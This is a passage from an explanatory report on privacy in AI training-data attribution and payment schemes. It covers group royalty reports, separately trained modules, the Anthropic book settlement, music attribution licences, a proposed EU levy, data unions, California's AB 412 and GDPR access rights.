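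The scores also describe how models of a certain design tend to respond to the data. They can't show what happened in the developer's own training run, so they would be weak evidence in a dispute over payment.

### Reports for groups of contributors

A developer can reveal less by publishing one score for each publisher, collection or other group. Group scores also solve one of the problems with duplicates. Removing A or A′ alone changes nothing, but if one publisher supplied both, removing that publisher's documents lowers the model's usefulness by 6.

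The groups need a minimum size. If a developer reports royalties by subject and only one author wrote about living with schizophrenia, that subject's total is the author's own royalty. The developer could require at least ten authors in each group and combine smaller groups under "other". The minimum has to be a number of people, because one person may have written all 500 posts in a collection.

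A minimum size doesn't prevent subtraction. Suppose a developer publishes two totals for a fictional publisher, Northgate.

| Group | Authors | Royalties |
|---|---|---|
| All Northgate authors | 12 | £8,400 |
| Northgate novelists | 11 | £6,100 |

Each group has more than ten authors, but the difference between their totals shows that Northgate's only other author earned £2,300. Anyone can find that person's name in the publisher's catalogue. Comparing reports from different months can also reveal one person's earnings. If one novelist leaves, the fall in the novelists' total gives a rough idea of what that person was earning, though the other royalties will also have changed.

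One member can also dominate a group. If one bestseller earned most of the £6,100, the total reveals roughly how much that book's author received. Statistical agencies face the same problem with business data and often withhold a total if one or two companies account for most of it.

The developer can reduce these risks by using groups that don't overlap, keeping them fixed for a set period, and withholding any total that would expose someone by subtraction. In the example, leaving out the novelists' total would be enough. But these rules require the developer to guess what readers already know. Eleven of the authors could still share their royalty statements and work out what the twelfth earned. Adding noise to the totals limits this leak whatever the readers know, and large groups need relatively little noise.

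The same kind of subtraction can work on models. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) describes a market in which sellers train their own models and a buyer tests merged versions to estimate each seller's Shapley value. The buyer might recover a seller's model by subtracting one merged model's parameters from another's. To prevent this, the system rearranges each merged model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes subtraction useless. However, a buyer who can run both merged models can still compare their answers to see what the seller's model added.

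### Models that keep sources separate

Attribution is difficult partly because training mixes every source into the same parameters. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* compares this to addition. Someone who sees only the total 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. The paper proposes attribution-based control, which keeps sources apart so that data owners can choose which answers their data supports and users can choose which sources to rely on.

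In the proposed design, a shared part of the model would learn what many sources have in common, such as grammar and arithmetic. Private training would keep it from learning anything found in only one source. Facts specific to one source would stay in a separate database or section of the model, which the source's owner could switch on or off. OpenMined acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether models can separate common from source-specific knowledge, divide the specific part by owner, and combine the parts efficiently.

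Keeping sources apart may also reduce accuracy. OpenMined cites a 2016 experiment in which private training lowered a model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.3% to 90%. In a 2018 experiment, accuracy fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when the data was divided between participants who each had different kinds of examples. These tests are small and old, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy a modern language model would lose.

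FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. Each data owner starts from a shared public model and trains a module on their own data. The developer combines the modules without needing the data, and can leave out a module if its owner withdraws.

Separate modules make credit much easier to calculate, because the developer can measure a module's effect by switching it off, without retraining anything. With three owners, the developer can calculate exact Shapley values by running all eight combinations of modules. With 20 owners there are about a million combinations, but the developer could estimate the values from a sample. If two owners have the same data, switching off either module alone may still change nothing, so Shapley values are as useful here as they are for documents. But they describe each owner as a whole, so they can't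 show which of an owner's documents mattered.

Removing a module takes away everything it learned from its owner's data if the developer didn't also use that data elsewhere. Some of the data's influence will remain if the developer trained the shared part on the same documents or used the module's answers to train another model.

The same separation helps an attacker. Someone who obtains a hospital's module can run membership and extraction attacks against a model trained specifically on that hospital's patient data. An attacker who can't obtain the module but can choose which modules to use could compare answers with and without it to isolate what the hospital's data added. The hospital could protect individual patients by training its module with DP-SGD, but a list of the modules used for an answer would still reveal that the hospital took part.

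A database of documents is easier to manage than a module because the owner can delete one document at a time. But it may leak more, since the system passes the stored text to the model and a user might get the model to repeat it.

### Comparing the designs

The designs protect different things, and some of them require contributors to trust someone new.

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Whom contributors must trust | Main cost |
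|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc with secure training | Training data | Servers, model owner, customers and other data owners | At least two of the three servers in the tested set-up | Days or weeks of training for small models |
| SecDVA | Seller's data, buyer's model and test data | The other side and the platform | The platform, not to collude | Over two hours and 6,674 gigabytes for one batch |
| Verifiable attribution | Nothing from the verifier | – | The developer and the verifier with the data | Many training runs for both |
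| Substitute models | The developer's model, if it is private | The outsider | Anyone who holds the training set | Usually training one or more substitutes |
| Group reports | Individual scores | Readers | The developer with all data and scores | Little extra computation, but less detailed credit |
| Separately trained modules | Original documents | The developer and other owners | The developer, to protect modules and respect withdrawals | Each owner's training, and possibly lower accuracy |

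Developers could combine several of these designs. For example, each hospital could train its own module privately, and servers could use secure computation to measure the modules' effects on a confidential set of test questions, then publish noisy totals for groups of hospitals. Running the modules securely would take far less computation than training a whole model securely, but it would still take a lot for a large language model.

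## Payment, disclosure and audit schemes

A payment scheme needs some information about contributors, if only where to send the money. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors required names, addresses and copyright records, but no attribution scores. A Swedish music licence requires estimates of how much each song influenced the music an AI service generates. The information a scheme publishes can matter as much for privacy as the information it holds.

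### Paying for inclusion

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books, including millions downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each eligible book, before costs and fees. Because the amount is the same for every book, nobody had to estimate how much each one affected a model.

A book could be on the settlement's list without being in a released model's training data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, was in the training data of its commercially released language models. A book's presence on the list therefore shows only that Anthropic downloaded it.

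To make the list, Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers all of the roughly 7 million files it had downloaded. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains that the lawyers generally took book numbers from the files and matched them with US Copyright Office records. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon book number and its owner had registered the US copyright in time. The final list has 482,460 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that foreign and unregistered works made up the vast majority of what Anthropic downloaded. Their owners get no share of the settlement money but can still sue.

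Even this simple scheme involved collecting a lot of personal information. The settlement's administrator gathered contact details from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches, and sent notices to 594,945 potential claimants. By 16 April 2026, claimants had come forward for 91.3% of the works.

Anyone can search the list by title, author or publisher. Each entry shows the author and copyright claimant from the official registration, along with the author's name from book-trade databases. If a novelist publishes under a pen name but registered the copyright under their legal name, the entry could show both names. The registration was already public, but a reader would have had to look it up.

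Equal payments also make earnings easy to estimate. An author with ten books on the list will share about $30,000 with the publishers, before costs and fees. The split stays private. Claimants can accept a default split for most books or use the percentages in their contracts, and a court-appointed special master decides disputes under seal. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC* gave 15 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, which would cover only works whose claimants agreed on the split.

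People who challenged the settlement in court had less privacy. The court's order names the objectors and gives one late applicant's medical reason for missing a deadline. Contributors who had to go to court to dispute an attribution score could be exposed in the same way.

### Paying for estimated influence

STIM, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Sweden, offers AI companies a licence with two kinds of payment. It divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. For generated music, it plans to pay the owners of the works that influenced each output. The AI service must hire an attribution provider, such as Sureel, to estimate that influence.

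STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested". If the results aren't reliable enough, it will divide the money according to how the AI service used the works in training. At first, services will submit their analyses monthly so that STIM can evaluate the technology. CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, was more confident in its launch announcement, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, which states that Sureel can trace each output to the works that influenced it, making revenues "auditable in real time".

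Canada's equivalent society, SOCAN, has approved a different provider, Musical AI. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that songwriters must opt in before AI companies can use their work. Musical AI then estimates each work's influence on a generated track and produces a report used to calculate royalties.

These providers learn a lot about contributors, including which of their works influence popular outputs, and that information would be useful to a rival record label. Warner Music Group bought Sureel in June 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026). Sureel will continue to operate as an independent platform, but Warner, which owns music, will now also own a company that helps decide how much other music earns. Contributors would have good reason to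 ask for an outside audit and a rule that keeps their scores from Warner's labels.

No independent test of either provider's accuracy appears to be public. Academic tests of music attribution give reasons for caution. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned three music generators on small sets of clips and used the resulting models to generate new tracks. They searched for the original clips in a library that also held 228,000 unrelated ones. The search methods ranked clips by how similar their embeddings were to the generated track's.

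When the clips came from one musician, the ten highest-ranked results included 31% of the correct clips on average, which is far better than chance but would leave out most of the sources. Averaged over all types of clip, the search found 49% of the correct clips for Stable Audio Open and 14% for AudioLDM2. Yu and Liu suggest that Stable Audio Open copies its training clips more closely. The search was less successful with six clips per musician than with three, even with extra training for the search method. Finding the sources would probably be harder still for a commercial generator trained on millions of songs, although a provider with access to the model could use better methods than similarity.

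An attribution method that finds the right songs must also get the size of each score right, because royalties depend on it. *What's a Credit Worth?* tested this by fine-tuning a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues and retraining it without each catalogue in turn. Two gradient methods, EK-FAC and a version of TRAK, ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. For six of the 22 artists, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the catalogue's measured contribution rose.

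In the paper's mix of fixed fee and royalty, the royalty rate rises with the accuracy of attribution:

royalty rate = I/α, where I = Cov(score, true contribution)/Var(score).

The royalty rate must be between 0 and 1. I is close to 1 when differences in the scores reflect real differences in contribution, and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. α measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income. If the noise is random, I equals s/(1 + s), where s is the variance of the true contributions divided by the variance of the noise. For the median artist, s was about 0.05, so I was about 0.048. With α = 2, that artist would get a royalty of 2.4% of the revenue credited to the catalogue. The rest of the pay would be a fixed fee. If s rose to 1, the royalty rate would be 25%.

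At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores accurate enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. This result depends on the paper's assumption that matching pay to contribution has value in itself. If the platform cared only about profit, a fixed fee would always be the better choice under the model.

A fixed fee reveals nothing about a song's influence, but setting a different fee for each artist requires other private information. In the paper's model, the fee depends on what the artist could earn without the deal and how much risk they will accept. Offering everyone the same terms avoids the need for this information, but the paper argues that it would drive away distinctive artists first, because they tend to have better alternatives. The paper doesn't test this on real contracts.

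Another option is to record which music is used to generate a particular track, instead of estimating influence afterwards. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes systems that do this. It also suggests that developers could disclose which works they trained on and treat payment for training as a separate question. A record of inputs is much easier to check than an influence score, but it covers only the music that the service deliberately uses for that track, not what the model learned in training.

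### Paying without tracing

*Sharing the Value of AI training*, published by the European think tank Open Future on 10 November 2026, proposes a single fund that would distribute money without tracing individual works. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into the fund if the models were trained on publicly available content. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

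In return, rights holders would lose their current right under EU copyright law to opt their publicly available work out of AI training. They could still keep it out by putting it behind a paywall or other access control, and could license it separately. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until someone sold access to the model.

Open Future argues that individual licensing mostly benefits the largest AI companies and rights holders, and can't reach most of the content used in training. A levy would also avoid attribution errors, because the payment depends on revenue rather than attribution scores. For the same reason, it would close the loophole that Keating and colleagues warn about, in which a company shifts attribution towards copyright-free data. Developers also wouldn't need to disclose which works they used.

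The main objection to the proposal is that it takes away people's right to refuse. Someone who writes a public blog about living with cancer may want other patients to read it but not want an AI company to train on it. Under this scheme they would have to accept the training or restrict access to the blog. A payment of a few euros would not make up for that, and many bloggers might not get even that because they don't belong to a collecting society.

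The levy would also weaken the link between use and payment, because a developer that used a little public content could owe the same percentage as one that used a lot. The collecting societies would still have to decide each person's share, and the usual sources, such as sales or registered works, give little indication of which texts helped a model. Open Future leaves the sizes of the shares undecided. It consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, among others, but takes sole responsibility for the proposal. Such companies would benefit from easier access to training data.

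Wührl and colleagues note that blanket licences can meet some financial goals without detailed attribution. A levy could do the same, but it would not give credit to contributors who want to be named.

### Data unions

A data union is an organisation run by its members that negotiates over their data as a group. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) explores how such a union could spread payments more evenly. It starts from a problem with paying by Shapley value. A buyer has to examine everyone's data to find out whose is valuable, but pays nothing to people whose data turns out to add nothing, so those people give up some privacy without being paid.

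In this scheme, the buyer never receives the original data. For each request, the union adds fresh random noise to a member's record and sends the noisy copy, which uses up some of that member's privacy budget. The buyer can request more copies and average them to reduce the noise. The union sets how much privacy budget each copy uses and how much the buyer can use per member. The buyer tries to train an accurate enough model while using as little privacy budget as possible.

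The researchers simulated this with Yelp reviews. A nearest-neighbour classifier had to predict whether people would find a review helpful, with a target accuracy of 69.6% on validation data. A buyer who chose reviews at random needed nearly all of them to reach the target within 100 rounds. One who chose by Shapley value could reach it with as little as 10% of the reviews, but first needed about ten noisy copies of every review to estimate those values.

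Another buyer balanced trying new reviews against returning to ones that had already proved useful. It usually reached the target if it could spend at least 20 units of privacy budget on each review. Trying more new reviews spread the spending more evenly across members. The researchers conclude that a union should guarantee every member a minimum payment, whatever their Shapley value.

The experiment involved no money. The privacy budget used on each person stood in for payment, so spreading "payment" more evenly also spread the privacy loss. Each copy had a stated privacy parameter of ε = 1, so 20 copies of the same review have a combined ε of 20. At that level, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of about 485 million, which is no real protection. A minimum payment is still a good idea, but the union could pay it from a common fund without releasing more copies of anyone's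 data.

The table compares what the main payment schemes need to know and who receives the information.

| Scheme | What it needs to know about a contributor | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Identity, contact and payment details, copyright registration, and the agreed split | The public can see the listed books and their authors. Co-claimants see their shared claim. |
| STIM licence | Registered works and their estimated influence on outputs | The attribution provider and STIM receive the analyses. |
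| Individual fixed fees | Works, likely income without the deal, and attitude to risk | The payer learns what the contributor will accept. |
| Open Future levy | Whatever collecting societies need to divide the fund | The fund learns each developer's revenue, but not which works it used. |
| Data union | The full data of every member | The union sees everything, and the buyer gets noisy copies. |

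### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and a description of other sources. For material collected from the web, developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

A list of the large websites a developer used usually doesn't tell contributors whether the developer used their work. A photographer might learn that a developer collected data from a photo-sharing site, but not which photographs it took. A small personal website might not appear on the list. Leaving it out protects its owner's privacy, but also keeps them from finding out whether the developer used their work.

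The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let copyright owners ask developers whether specific works were in their training data. An owner would prove their identity and supply copyright registration numbers. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies and send the owner a list of matches. This is close to per-record release, but without attribution scores. Contrary to some descriptions of the bill, its final version didn't require a public list.

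The bill did not become law. According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the state Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. The Senate's Appropriations Committee then held it back on 13 August. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

Supporters of the bill included SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors, and the Concept Art Association. They argued that artists can't enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, points out that artists can only find out whether a specific work was used by filing a lawsuit, which most can't afford. The Concept Art Association added that developers would benefit too, because they could show that they had not used someone's work.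 CalMatters reports that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that the bill did not restrict how companies train models.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a civil-liberties group, argued that the bill's demands are impossible to meet because developers can't reliably match online material with copyright records. For example, someone may register hundreds of photographs together under one number, with little information about each. The group also said that copyright owners can already sue, and warned that the costs would favour large companies and that federal copyright law might override the bill.

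EFF was responding to the 28 May version of the bill, and later amendments met some of its objections. The final text covered only commercial models and required developers to search only after an owner supplied a registration number. But the problem with group registrations remained. A developer can't tell from a number what a photograph looks like, and the bill did not let developers insist on a copy good enough to train on. A low-resolution copy would often be enough to search for a match.

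The bill would also have created records about the people who made requests. Developers would have had to keep every request for as long as the model was in commercial use, plus five years. They could have used the information only for purposes compatible with the request, but an artist who works under a pseudonym would still have had to identify themselves to the company they were worried about.

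### Personal data

Copyright disclosure laws do little for people who appear in a text but didn't write it. A patient whose story is in a journalist's book has no right to ask about that book under a law like AB 412. An existing California law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information, but not whose. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to anyone whose personal data a company holds, whether or not they own a copyright.

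The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers would like their models to count as anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out when they can in its Opinion 28/2024. Regulators must judge each model separately. Taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, two things must both be very unlikely:

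- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself.
- Someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. An AUC near 0.5 on a membership test isn't enough, because it shows only that the average risk is low, and a few unusual records may still be exposed. The opinion mentions membership inference and extraction tests as relevant evidence and differential privacy as a relevant safeguard, but doesn't set a required value for ε or AUC. Developers also have to document what they did. If the documents don't show that the model is anonymous, a regulator can conclude that it isn't.

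Even if a model is anonymous, the GDPR still applies to any training documents the developer keeps and to any list of attribution scores linked to named contributors. A payment scheme based on attribution could therefore create personal data that the developer would not otherwise hold.

The GDPR also gives people a right of access, which lets them ask whether a company is processing their personal data and, if so, obtain a copy and any available information about its source. A developer that still has the training data might have to search it to answer properly. The company normally has one month to reply, with up to two more for complex requests.

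Searching for a person is harder than searching for a registered book. A search for "Maria Garcia" would return text about thousands of people and miss a post that described one of them without using her name. If the developer can show that it can't identify the person, it may not have to comply with a request unless she supplies more information, such as a web address or a passage she wrote. The developer must also protect other people mentioned in the same document.

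A developer that answers a person's access request may deliberately tell them that their data was in the training set. This is usually a benefit to the person and not a leak, because the data is about them, as long as the developer has checked who is asking. The right of access does not require the developer to calculate an attribution score. But if the developer has already calculated one and linked it to that person, the score is probably personal data too, and they could ask to see it.

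### Who checks the training data

Audits can disclose much less than publication, depending on who does the search.

| Who searches | What they see | Main privacy risk | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspector | All of the training data | The inspector leaks or misuses it | Contributors have to trust the inspector |
| Contributor | Matches to their own data | An impostor asks about someone else | The developer's search may miss matches |
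| Anyone, with a public tool | Matches to any text they enter | Anyone can check on anyone | It may not cover the data the developer used |

In the Anthropic settlement, the authors' lawyers first examined the 7 million files in a confidential inspection, and a public search tool followed. The inspection made the list of works credible because the lawyers worked from the files Anthropic had downloaded. If the list had been kept private and only the owners had been written to, those the administrator couldn't reach would have had no way to discover that they could claim.

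A public search tool can mislead people if its data differs from the data behind a settlement's list. Many authors found their books in a LibGen search tool published by *The Atlantic*, but not on the settlement's list. The Authors Guild explains that the magazine's data dates from March 2025, while Anthropic downloaded its books in 2021 and 2022 and may not have taken every book then available. Some of the books it did download also did not meet the settlement's copyright rules. A match in the magazine's tool shows that a book was in a pirate library, but not that a particular company copied it.

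Public tools can also be useful for credit. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows people the training songs most similar to a track they have generated. The 26 people who tried it responded very positively, and it encouraged them to explore the training music. This approach suits music whose creators want an audience, but it would be a bad way to handle private recordings. It also measures similarity, not influence.

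Letting contributors check only their own documents is safer for sensitive data. The developer still has to verify who is asking, or an employer could paste in an anonymous complaint about the company and learn whether it was in the training data. Someone who blogs under a pseudonym could prove control of the blog by temporarily posting a code there, without giving a legal name. That wouldn't work for a post on a site that no longer exists.

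Contributors who get a negative answer can't tell whether the developer didn't use their work or failed to find it. An inspector could test this without publishing any of the data. If the inspector submits 300 random documents from the training set and the developer's search finds all of them, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a search that missed 1% of documents would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 300. The inspector should also submit paraphrases and excerpts, which are harder to find, and documents from outside the training set, to see how often the search reports a false match.
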